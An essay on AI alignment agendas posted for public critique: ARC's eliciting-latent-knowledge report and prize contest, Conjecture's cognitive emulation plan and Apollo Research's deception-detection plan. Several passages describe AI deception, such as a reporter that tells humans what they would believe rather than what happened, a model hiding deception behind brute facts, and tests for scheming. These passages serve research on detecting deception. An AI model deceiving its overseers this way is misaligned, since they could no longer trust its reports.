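# Publishing AI Safety Research Agendas for Critique Before the Work Is Done

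## What does it mean to publish a research agenda for critique, and who answers?

A research agenda sets out which problems a person or group will work on, what methods they will use, and why success would matter. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, researchers often post their agendas on the Alignment Forum, a public website, and ask other researchers to look for flaws. They hope to get this criticism early, while the plan is still easy to change.

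A research agenda differs from a paper, a grant proposal or a progress report mostly in what a reader can do with it. Readers of a paper can check its conclusions against the evidence. An agenda contains little evidence to check, so its readers have to ask whether the problem matters and whether the method could ever solve it. A grant proposal may contain the same plan word for word, but it goes to a funder, usually in confidence and with a budget, and the funder answers yes or no. A progress report describes what a group has already done.

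In practice these overlap. *Research Agendas*, an index page on LessWrong, the larger discussion site that shares its posts with the Forum, defines agendas to include both areas that people are already working on and areas they think others should take up, so the work may already have begun.

### The Alignment Forum

The Forum replaced a narrower site, the Agent Foundations Forum, where a small group had discussed the mathematics of idealised agents since about 2015. The new site opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The LessWrong team built it and still runs it. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) describes it as a hub for technical alignment research, with a core goal of making it easier for new people to start.

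The site's help page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, explains why the team prefers a forum to a journal. The page dates from 2021 and was still online in November 2026. The team grants that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but it now favours a forum because publication is immediate, links are easy to share, and many readers can rate quality at once. It calls this rating "peer review"; the quotation marks are the team's own.

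About 50 to 100 members can post and comment directly on the AI Alignment Forum and promote other people's posts and comments to it from LessWrong. Doing alignment research for a living does not guarantee membership. Everyone else writes on LessWrong, where every Forum post also appears and anyone with an account can comment. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts to the Forum. In the notice they receive, *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the Forum promises a decision within three days. LessWrong readers can comment in the meantime.

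A single agenda therefore has two audiences and, in effect, two comment threads. The LessWrong thread contains every comment, while the Forum's contains only comments that members wrote or that someone promoted. Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the totals, called karma, affect what other people see. The sites keep separate scores, and the Forum displays only its own so that they reflect the opinion of people in the field.

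The arrangement can shut out people with something to say. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had written a survey of seventy papers with Owen Shen complained that he could not answer comments on it because he was not a member. The Forum's team replied that being a member is closer to being a curator than an author, and that it almost never invites anyone without a long record. The help page from the same year does promise that people whose posts reach the Forum can join the discussion of them. Without that access, authors can't ask their critics there what they meant.

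### From MIRI's agenda to the present

The practice is older than the Forum. At the end of 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a technical agenda by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are actually beneficial, and keeping the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. They then discussed six research topics and defended their choice of those six in a final section. That section is probably the most useful to a critic because it gives reasons that could be wrong. Fallenstein and Soares also described work already under way on some of the problems, so even this early agenda was only partly a plan for future work.

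Several agendas followed in 2018. Vanessa Kosoy posted *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, a programme for proving mathematical guarantees about safe agents. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind posted an agenda on reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict human judgements of behaviour and then train an agent to score well according to that model. A LessWrong user called zhukeepa wrote an FAQ on the agenda of Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. LessWrong's index lists 37 comments on Kosoy's post, 12 on Krakovna's and 74 on the FAQ, the only one of the three that the plan's owner did not write. Comment counts are a crude measure of discussion, though, because they include the authors' own replies.

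That index now holds about 180 posts, and their writers want different things from readers. Some describe a plan they mean to carry out themselves. Kosoy's agenda is one example, and the Alignment Journal, a new venue where she sits on the editorial board, still lists her as leading it in 2026. The plans of the safety organisations Conjecture and Apollo Research are others. Useful criticism of such a plan gives its owners a reason to drop it, narrow it or reorder the work.

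Other researchers ask readers to help solve an open problem. On 14 December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, posted a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. The post has 90 comments as listed on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and ARC later ran a prize contest for solutions. Readers can help with a problem like this by proposing an answer or showing where someone else's fails, which is a more clearly defined task than judging a strategy.

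Funders publish lists of problems for other people to take up. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, introduced twelve posts on behalf of the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute runs this fund of over £15 million, which is backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. About four months later, the Forum's listing showed no comments on any of the posts. This is weak evidence of indifference, because people naturally respond to a call for proposals by applying, and the Forum's count may omit remarks that stayed on LessWrong.

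Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, explicitly invited LessWrong readers to criticise its research priorities. It had set these out in a guide to 21 research areas, published with a call for proposals in early 2025, and planned to award $40 million in grants. The staff gave critics specific judgments to dispute by starring their favourite topics and putting a dagger on those that would face a high bar, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI.

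### How criticism is supposed to help

For early critique to save anyone money, four things have to happen in turn.

1. The flaw is visible on paper. A false assumption or a forgotten case can show up in the text, but a method that breaks only when someone trains a model will look fine. The authors also have to state their assumptions precisely enough for someone to disagree.
2. A competent reader notices it. That takes the right background and enough time to read closely, and it helps if the reader does not share the authors' blind spots.
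3. The reader tells the authors, clearly enough for them to act on it. Writing a careful objection can take hours, and the critic usually gets little in return.
4. The authors change course before they spend the money. They have to find the objection convincing, and they have to be free to act on it, which is harder once they have hired people for the original plan.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so roughly three in four flaws remain.

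Publication mainly improves the second and third steps, by adding readers. If each of *n* readers independently has a chance *q* of spotting and reporting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With twenty readers at 5% each, that chance is 64%. Three colleagues would each need a chance of about 29% to do as well. This is the best argument for posting a plan in public, but it assumes that readers act independently. Specialists in a small field have read the same things and tend to miss the same flaws, and each may leave the objection for someone else to write.

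### Who actually comments

Adam Shimi (2021), in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, tried to increase the supply of critique. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret proposed to review Alignment Forum posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and work towards guidelines for an official review process.

Shimi's own experience was part of his motive. In a short note on the Forum, he wrote that he got no feedback "99% of the time" on what he posted there, whereas people he sent drafts to directly always made some useful remarks. His explanation was that people are obliged to respond when they receive a draft or a journal editor's request, but not when they read a forum post. He said he was guilty of this too, having just spent a couple of hours on a colleague's 25-page draft when he hadn't left decent feedback on the Forum for a long time. The percentage is surely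 a figure of speech, and this is one person's experience. But when he asked for posts to review, Charlie Steiner, another regular, offered one that had also never received feedback.

The researcher John Wentworth wrote the most popular reply to Shimi's request. He argued that much of what people post on the Forum is exploratory and that readers should tolerate its loose ends, but that authors who feel confident in a result should be able to invite everyone to try to refute it. Agendas don't fit this division well, because their authors want that scrutiny when their ideas are least finished.

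Gordon Seidoh Worley then nominated his own agenda, on clarifying what human values are. Shimi wondered whether such a post could be reviewed at all, and suggested that the reviewable part was the underlying research. Collman disagreed. He thought early review was useful when an agenda relies on specific assumptions and arguments to justify its direction, but he worried that reviewers would push people towards directions that are easy to justify.

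Collman's argument seems stronger. Critics can challenge the claim that a certain problem is the bottleneck, or that a certain method could address it, before any results exist. The group's second review supports him, at least in showing that such critique is feasible. In it, Jérémy Perret summarised Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda*, identified its hypotheses and examined its relevance to the field, none of which required a finished experiment. Shimi's doubt still holds for flaws that only experiments would expose.

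No official process came of it in the next couple of years. The LessWrong team then returned to the subject in *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, suggesting as a stopgap that researchers assess alignment posts from 2021 through LessWrong's yearly review of older writing. That review comes a year or more after posting, which is too late to count as early critique.

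Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that even this would help. He predicted that reviewers would repeat familiar disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing instead of engaging with its details. Comments on the two sites rarely engaged with details, he said, and typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. He added that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix confused work. Another commenter replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes, and Shah agreed but did not change his prediction.

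Shah's objection applies only partly to agendas. An agenda has few technical details to get wrong, and its owner needs to know whether the work is worth doing, so the habit he complains of could be useful here. Another of his remarks should worry someone posting an agenda more. He said that he had already spent about six months debating these basic disagreements, and that the hard part was finding any approach that made progress. If that is typical, people who post agendas will often hear objections they already knew about and had rejected.

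Shah also said that he gives researchers feedback in private, and that making it public might take ten times the work. So an agenda with few public comments may still have received a good deal of private criticism.

Explicitly asking for comments does not reliably bring detailed ones either. David Krueger and Usman Anwar presented the Forum with an agenda with more than 35 authors and over 200 research directions, and told readers that their comments could help inform the research. The Forum page shows one outside comment, from a reader who feared that the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs" would suggest that developers already know how to make a system safe if they give up enough performance. Someone, apparently Krueger, replied that this was a really interesting point and kept the phrase for the time being.

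### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal is the newest attempt to get more of reviewers' time. Its founders argued in their first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, that peer review is in short supply because reviewers get so little for it. They proposed to pay reviewers and credit them by name, which supplies something like the obligation that Shimi found missing. They also proposed to publish with each accepted paper a short guide by its reviewers explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are.

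MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. On the same day, the journal's site showed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. Kosoy is a senior editor, and Christiano and Krakovna are advisers, so all three of the 2018 agendas are connected to the journal.

However, the Alignment Journal declines without review "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution", so it will do little for a bare plan. A plan built around a new theorem or formal framework might pass this screening. A LessWrong reader asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental setup, before the results, as journals do with Registered Reports. A member of the team behind *An Alignment Journal* replied that this was probably a low priority,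 since the conceptual work they hoped to publish was less prone to publication bias than psychology or economics.

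## Did outside criticism improve ARC's plan?

ARC did an unusual amount to make criticism easy. It told readers exactly what would count as a refutation and paid people to take part, so if early critique can improve a research plan, it should have improved ARC's.

ARC was about a year old and consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu when it published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which they wrote with Ajeya Cotra. The report described the problem they were already working on, the strategies they had tried and why each one failed, so it was as much an account of work in progress as a plan.

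### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an example in which an AI controls the defences of a vault holding a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they would approve of.

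Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the picture into account. That information is its latent knowledge, and ARC wants to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

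The obvious approach, training the reporter on easy cases where people are sure what happened, may not make it honest in hard ones, because two very different reporters would pass this training. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, puts the predictor's information into human terms, so it reports that the diamond has gone. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the video would believe, which is that the diamond is still there.

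The direct translator bases its answers on the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator bases its answers on the actions and the predicted video. Their answers match in every easy case, so they get the same training score, and nobody knows which one training would produce. If the people labelling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

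### Builder and breaker

ARC works on this problem through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a conceivable situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the situation contradicts itself or that the strategy would still work there, but not that the situation is unlikely. If the builder can't rebut the counterexample, the builder needs a new strategy.

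The human simulator is the breaker's counterexample to training on easy cases. The builder might then have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, so that the labels come from someone who knows the trick. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. Next, the builder gives the operator AI assistants that help people understand more of what the predictor has learned. The breaker replies that discovering facts by training a network may take less computation than any process that also explains them to people. With the same amount of computation, the predictor would still contain information that the assisted humans lacked.

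A valid counterexample must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to know this. A stranger without a laboratory or reputation can meet that standard. The method therefore helps with two of the steps that early critique depends on, because it gets flaws written down and shows critics what form an objection should take. Conjecture's later plan gave its readers much less to work with.

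The game can't show whether researchers should aim for a strategy that works in every conceivable situation. Christiano and colleagues defended that aim because they feared that a method good enough for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, since researchers can test ideas against simple imaginary examples without waiting for experiments.

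### The contest

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new training strategies. A strategy earned at least $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, even if ARC could break it with a new one. The top prize was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Entrants could email a rough outline and, if ARC had time, hear whether it was likely to qualify.

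Outsiders mostly proposed solutions, while ARC did most of the work of finding counterexamples to them. ARC also offered to reward new counterexamples, but it was mainly paying for solutions to its problem, and it offered no prize for arguing that the problem was the wrong one to work on.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 early proposals from 25 people. By ARC's count, eight of the entrants shared $70,000. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000.

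Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change continuously. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The first nine attempts are visible in the video. On the tenth, the screen goes up in about two milliseconds, entirely between two frames, so the video looks normal.

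The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical in reality, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports a missing diamond nine times and then switches its answer. This suggests penalising any reporter whose answers jump when the world has changed only a little. The training process cannot directly measure how much the world has changed, but it can compare the predictor's internal states. For two nearby states *z* and *z*′, it could add a penalty that grows with the difference between the reporter's answers, *r*(*z*) and *r*(*z*′).

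The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the predictor's state, but the new sentence describes a completely different world. An honest reporter has to change its answer, so it incurs a penalty. The human simulator can easily be smoother, so training may select it instead.

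One possible fix is to make the predictor use a smoother representation, perhaps one in which the world develops continuously over time. ARC pointed out that jumps would still occur, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that avoided this problem, though it had not proved that none exists.

ARC gave Marks's idea a more specific answer than most forum posts get, but it rejected the idea because of a predictor that may never be built. His penalty might still be useful if the internal states of real networks mostly vary smoothly with the world. Christiano and colleagues had written that even some of the simplest approaches seemed likely to play a role in practice.

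ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC said several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and that their number and quality had surprised it. Most entries, however, followed approaches it had already considered.

ARC also said it had underestimated how much the proposals would resemble one another. Its summary lists sixteen entries, from eighteen people, under the single idea of training the reporter to give answers that are useful to another AI. ARC objected that the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. This much overlap weakens the argument that twenty readers will catch what three colleagues miss. The entrants had all started from the same long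 report, which probably made them think more alike.

The contest was therefore an expensive way to get new ideas, but ARC had other aims. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, invited questions "no matter how basic or confused" and mentioned that ARC was hiring. ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, told potential entrants that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, and by 2026 he was ARC's vice-president of research. The contest may not be why he joined, but ARC was hoping for hires like his.

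### What a newcomer made of it

One entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later reviewed the ELK report on LessWrong. The entrant had learned most from watching the builder and breaker at work, and found that having to explain why a strategy might train a dishonest AI made the alignment problem much clearer. Newcomers also worked on ELK together, holding weekend retreats and arguing about training strategies over lunch. The entrant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, who later became a research resident at Anthropic. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite possibly more than 500.

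The same review contains a kind of criticism that ARC did not ask for in the contest. Many readers could not tell how ELK fitted into a larger plan. They wondered whether it was the whole alignment problem, where the powerful predictor would come from, and whether the reporter would need to be superintelligent too. Christiano answered some of these questions in later comments, but the reviewer thought the report should have explained the bigger picture more fully.

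The reviewer also found it strange to reject a proposal over a single counterexample. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of disaster, and to ask what ARC would do if powerful AI were two years away and the worst case still unsolved. This is a good objection to using the game to choose what developers should do, but a weaker one to using it to generate ideas, because a strict standard lets researchers discard bad ideas quickly. ARC does not seem to have changed its target in response, since an outside directory of safety research still lists it as the worst case in its entry *Heuristic explanations*.

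The reviewer also had some sympathy for the worry that ELK had reduced independent thinking about alignment. The overlap among the contest entries fits this worry, but people working on the same contest problem will naturally produce similar answers. Determining whether ELK narrowed the field would require knowing what the entrants would otherwise have worked on.

### Soares's objection

In July 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI, a co-author of its 2014 agenda, published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of alignment*. He argued that hardly anyone was working on what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He discussed a series of researchers' plans through imaginary dialogues. Ryan Greenblatt represented ELK in his dialogue because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK. Soares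 warned that he was probably misunderstanding the plans in important ways.

Soares criticized the plan to train a reporter alongside a developing AI. The reporter was meant to reveal when the AI began to contemplate deception, so that the developers could train this out. Soares doubted that the AI's new abilities would all come from training. Most human technology came from culture, not from changes in our genes, and an AI might likewise improve in ways that its developers' training could not easily correct. He also expected the AI to develop concepts that the reporter could not interpret. A reporter that could interpret them would need to be very capable itself, and then someone would have to keep the reporter honest.

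Christiano replied at length in the comments. He said he often thought about other sources of ability, such as an AI that searches for good plans internally or works out better ways to think. He considered some of these real problems, but none fatal to ARC's approach. On the uninterpretable concepts, he thought Soares was saying only that ARC might fail to solve ELK. Christiano asked for an example of something an AI might be thinking that a reporter could not follow, and found the objection too vague to use without one.

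John Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely may be the hardest part of solving it, in which case a group that only works on concrete problems will miss that part. Christiano replied by analogy that a cryptographer who fixes a known kind of attack is making progress, even if a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He added that he would very much like to hear a good argument for a danger that nobody could illustrate, but had not yet found a persuasive one.

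Christiano was right that ARC could do little with Soares's objection as it stood, because it did not identify a strategy to drop or an alternative to try. But Wentworth identified a weakness in how ARC invited criticism. Someone who suspects that the whole approach is aimed at the wrong problem may have no counterexample to offer, and ARC's builder-breaker method cannot use a suspicion without one. The exchange clarified the disagreement but did not change ARC's plan.

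### What changed, and who changed it

The biggest change in ARC's plan, its move to "heuristic arguments", came from within ARC. In the same comment thread, Christiano mentioned that ARC was already trying to solve ELK this way, so Soares's post can't have prompted the change.

A heuristic argument estimates something without proving it, usually by presuming that two things are independent until someone finds a connection. For example, about one number in ln *n* is prime near a large number *n*. If whether *n* is prime were independent of whether *n* + 2 is, both would be prime about 1/(ln *n*)² of the time. But *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is odd, and correcting for this raises the estimate. ARC wants to estimate the behaviour of neural networks in the same way, starting from independence and making corrections as it finds structure. Together, the corrections would explain why the network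 behaves as it does.

In the vault example, the predictor normally shows a diamond on camera because there is a diamond in the room. An explanation of that process might help developers notice when the predictor shows a diamond for some other reason, such as a screen. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. On its website, ARC described formal explanations of neural networks as the most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report.

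Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard. The work took much longer, and for some years ARC published little about its overall plan. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives part of the reason. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, volunteered to write up its plans for the public, but kept putting it off because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. Outsiders had little chance of criticising the plan well when even a researcher inside ARC could not describe it to their satisfaction.

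By the time he left, Matolcsi was very sceptical of the agenda, and he wrote up his objections with ARC's support. One concerned patterns that a language model learns but that have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". If ARC's method accepts some patterns as brute facts, it might also accept "the model behaves well" as one, when the real explanation is that the model is deceiving its developers.

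An ARC researcher first replied that a more limited goal would still be worth reaching. After thinking it over and talking to others, he agreed that no realistic application could avoid the question. "I have moved in your direction," he wrote, and he thought ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent. The critic, who had spent more than a year at ARC, won a clearer concession from it than any other critic did.

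In 2026 a researcher who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, added that the plan had changed. ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to learn brute facts only about data from outside. This answers much of Matolcsi's objection but makes the plan more ambitious. It is less clear that he caused the change, since the researcher attributed it to the plan becoming more concrete over the previous year. The parallel work does not seem to have gone far. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher giving his own view in 2026 wrote that ARC had spent very little time on concrete problems involving real-world data.

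ARC welcomed a critique from a true outsider, but its effect on the plan was similarly uncertain. In a comment on Jacob Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a reader with a background in mathematics argued that ARC had built a very large plan on one undefended idea. The reader compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple grids of cells that update by fixed rules. The ARC author who replied called it probably the best critique he had read since ARC began work on heuristic explanations, and said such thoughtful outside feedback was very rare. He admitted that ARC had focused too much on one specific version of the idea, but said its research had already been moving away from that version.

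Outsiders can take credit for some smaller changes. When ARC opened the contest, it gave $11,000 to four people who had already made proposals, and it added counterexamples to their ideas to the list that later entrants had to beat. After Karnofsky asked why some very simple steps would not solve ELK, ARC added an explanation to the report. However, he was reading a draft, and as a board member he was hardly an outsider.

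ARC's current plan is easier to test than its old one. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director and set out two bets, that everything a computation does has a good explanation and that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the labour of ARC's researchers obsolete. He thought that if the plan fails, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

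A central technical goal is now to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, at least as accurately as running it on samples would with the same amount of computing. Anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the diamond-in-the-vault problem, is mostly on hold. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that its author cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

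In 2026 ARC again sought outside help through a public contest, which it launched with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants try to improve ARC's estimation algorithms for simple networks with random weights. This task is much narrower than ELK, but ARC can judge an entry by running it, whereas in 2022 it had to think of a counterexample to judge one.

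## What happened after Conjecture and Apollo Research published their plans?

Unlike ARC, Conjecture and Apollo Research did not tell critics what would refute their plans. Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, started work in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. Its first agenda combined interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) with conceptual work on language models and some philosophy about why alignment is hard and how to make progress on it.

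That November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reviewed the company's first eight months in *Conjecture* and concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its main interpretability project addressed the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The team proposed studying polytopes, regions within which the network's calculation stays linear, and found that these mixed fewer meanings together than neurons did. But nobody could do anything new with the finding, and the company called its practical use negligible. A popular post that described language models as simulators had taken months, and experienced researchers told the company it did not help.

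Leahy and colleagues regretted spending so much of this time on polish. They had spent a few months making their research legible to funders and had overestimated how much this would help them raise money. They also admitted that they hadn't wanted to embarrass themselves. They even thought they had spent too long revising the polytope paper in response to feedback. Advocates of early critique tend to forget that such revisions take time. Leahy and colleagues still wanted more criticism, and they resolved to get it by publishing rougher work faster.

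Outsiders had some influence on that decision. Conversations with interpretability researchers had persuaded Conjecture that short, unfinished experiments were worth sharing. Ben Pace, of the LessWrong team, commented that he had mainly advised the company to publish its ideas so that other people could evaluate them. Another commenter, Alex Flint, asked how the company chose what to work on in its new two-week research sprints, but nobody from Conjecture answered him on the Forum page.

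The company also said it was drafting a new agenda and wanted feedback once the agenda was ready. It still believed in backing many ideas but lacked the resources to do so, so it would concentrate on one.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture posted the new agenda on 25 February 2023. It called the plan cognitive emulation, or CoEm, and proposed to build AI systems that reason roughly as people do and have abilities within human limits. A CoEm would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. It would imitate the steps of human thought without copying the brain's neurons, and engineers could implement a step with ordinary code or a neural network as long as the step behaved as expected.

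Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody understands how. Most of a modern language model is Magic. Developers usually make models more capable by adding computing power, which also adds Magic. Conjecture wanted to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it remained. Engineers who understood the rest of the system could predict what it could do and keep its abilities within the human range, which society already has some experience of managing. Researchers could then use these systems to work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. As a test of whether a system qualified, Conjecture suggested that it should be able to replace the people in any larger scheme without much changing how the scheme works.

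This explained why Conjecture wanted such systems but included little about how it would build them. The company withheld most of the technical detail on the grounds that other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

Many readers asked for things the plan left out. One requested a single concrete research path, because alignment problems tend to show up in concrete paths. Another guessed that the plan involved a lot of interpretability, but pointed out that the one relevant result they had studied closely held clearly only for single-layer linear models. The bluntest commenter considered the post a wish rather than a research agenda, because if anyone could follow its instruction to build humanlike systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would remain.

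Other readers doubted that CoEm could compete with ordinary deep learning. One asked whether Conjecture was counting on lawmakers to ban the alternatives. Another liked the general approach but thought the project would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. This reader estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million dollars.

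Several critics were still glad that Conjecture had published. One disliked the post because it gave too little detail to evaluate, but looked forward to the answers. Another commended any proposal that was not obviously bad and was really different from everyone else's.

A later commenter raised what may be the most useful objection, without needing any technical detail. A single humanlike AI working at human speed gives its owner little more than a new employee would. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster could do far more, but together they would be a different kind of system, and Conjecture had not explained what would keep that system aligned. Conjecture could probably have answered this without revealing anything dangerous.

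Three readers put more work into their feedback. Each reread the proposal and listed questions, and after discussing them for a few hours, they published a combined list as a separate post. They asked for examples of powerful systems that people already understood, and for an example of an experiment that would belong to the agenda. They also asked how understanding a system now would help forecast what it could do later, pointing out that someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would still not know what that person could do at thirty. They doubted that people are as easy to redirect towards new goals as Conjecture had assumed. The copy of their post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has no comments.

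### The anonymous critique

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the EA Forum. They judged its research to be low quality and thought all of it combined would fall short of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind of conference publication. They said Conjecture's posts often left assumptions unstated and relied on cherry-picked evidence.

Conjecture thought it had polished its work too much, but the critics found many of its posts hard to understand and thought it published too readily. Both could be right, because a post written to impress funders can still be hard for a researcher to check.

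The critics were sceptical of CoEm but said they had too little information to evaluate it properly. They noted that readers had asked for a research path, the strategic assumptions and more detail, and that Conjecture had not addressed those comments almost four months later. They suggested that Conjecture could show the details to a few trusted researchers if they were too dangerous to publish.

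In a response further down the same page, Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line, saying that it contained inaccuracies, attacked outdated strategies and drew on private conversations. It agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already written this publicly. It also complained that the critics had not engaged with its current direction, and asked them to rewrite the piece as a set of questions or take part in a debate. The complaint about outdated strategies is partly fair, since much of the critique concerned work from 2022. But Conjecture already had questions to answer about its current direction, which readers had been asking since February.

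Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, was one of Conjecture's defenders. He argued that publishing preliminary findings lets other people criticise work earlier, and that a group making long-shot bets will usually have little to show at first. Some of Conjecture's rough results had led independent researchers he knew to change direction. The critics answered that they needed some way to judge organisations by their output, and that $10 million and twenty people was a lot to devote to speculation.

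Outsiders can't easily tell how far Conjecture had got with CoEm by 2026, because the company chose to withhold the kind of details that would show it. Conjecture changed its plan in 2023 because of its own review and a shortage of money, and public criticism of CoEm led to no visible revision. According to the critics, many of the company's interpretability researchers left after the change. One of them was Lee Sharkey, who helped found Apollo.

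### Apollo's plan and its readers

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) presented a plan to detect AI systems that appear aligned but are secretly not. One of the plan's two arms was interpretability, where the team was already pursuing a new method for finding structure in a network without human labels and an existing approach to superposition. Superposition is the way networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. The team wanted to scale up its experiments and "fail fast", so that it could either commit to these ideas or drop them.

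The other arm was behavioural testing. Apollo planned to break deception down into component abilities, such as having goals, working out how to achieve them and understanding one's own situation. It would test for these separately, partly because this was safer than testing for full deception. Apollo expected sufficiently capable models to eventually fool every behavioural test, so it hoped to combine the two arms later.

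Apollo was mainly looking for money and collaborators. It was $1.4 million short for its first year and thought it could use another $7 million to $10 million. It offered to address potential funders' questions and concerns but did not ask readers to find flaws in the plan. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 in startup funding in June 2023, slightly more than the shortfall, according to its *Apollo Research* grant page.

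The LessWrong copy has eleven comments, two by Apollo staff and one by a bot. Most of the rest are friendly. On the EA Forum, readers of *Announcing Apollo Research* congratulated the organisation and asked about its legal form.

A few LessWrong commenters asked more searching questions. Lukas Finnveden asked whether Apollo would test models' ability to deceive or their inclination to. Hobbhahn replied that it would test both, starting with ability. Apollo would first look for components of deception while giving the model a lot of help, and then for more general deceptive abilities. It would then gradually withdraw the help, study which training methods make models more deceptive, and use the results to keep developers from deploying deceptive models.

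Jordan Taylor warned that it might be hard to find tests that are convincing when a model fails them but still leave time to react. Another reader asked why the team thought detecting deception was the most important and most tractable step. Neither received a reply. Sharkey did reply to a question about what should happen after a model fails a dangerous-capability test, and agreed that the field had neglected the issue. A year later Apollo was working on a framework for when developers should respond to signs of scheming, though this may have been unrelated to the comment.

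### The interpretability arm

Apollo did not publish its interpretability work for the first six months, fearing that it might help developers build more capable AI. In its first-year report, Apollo Research (2024) said that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, though it was unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew then. This is good evidence that an organisation can feel the lack of outside criticism, but Apollo did not say what the feedback would have changed.

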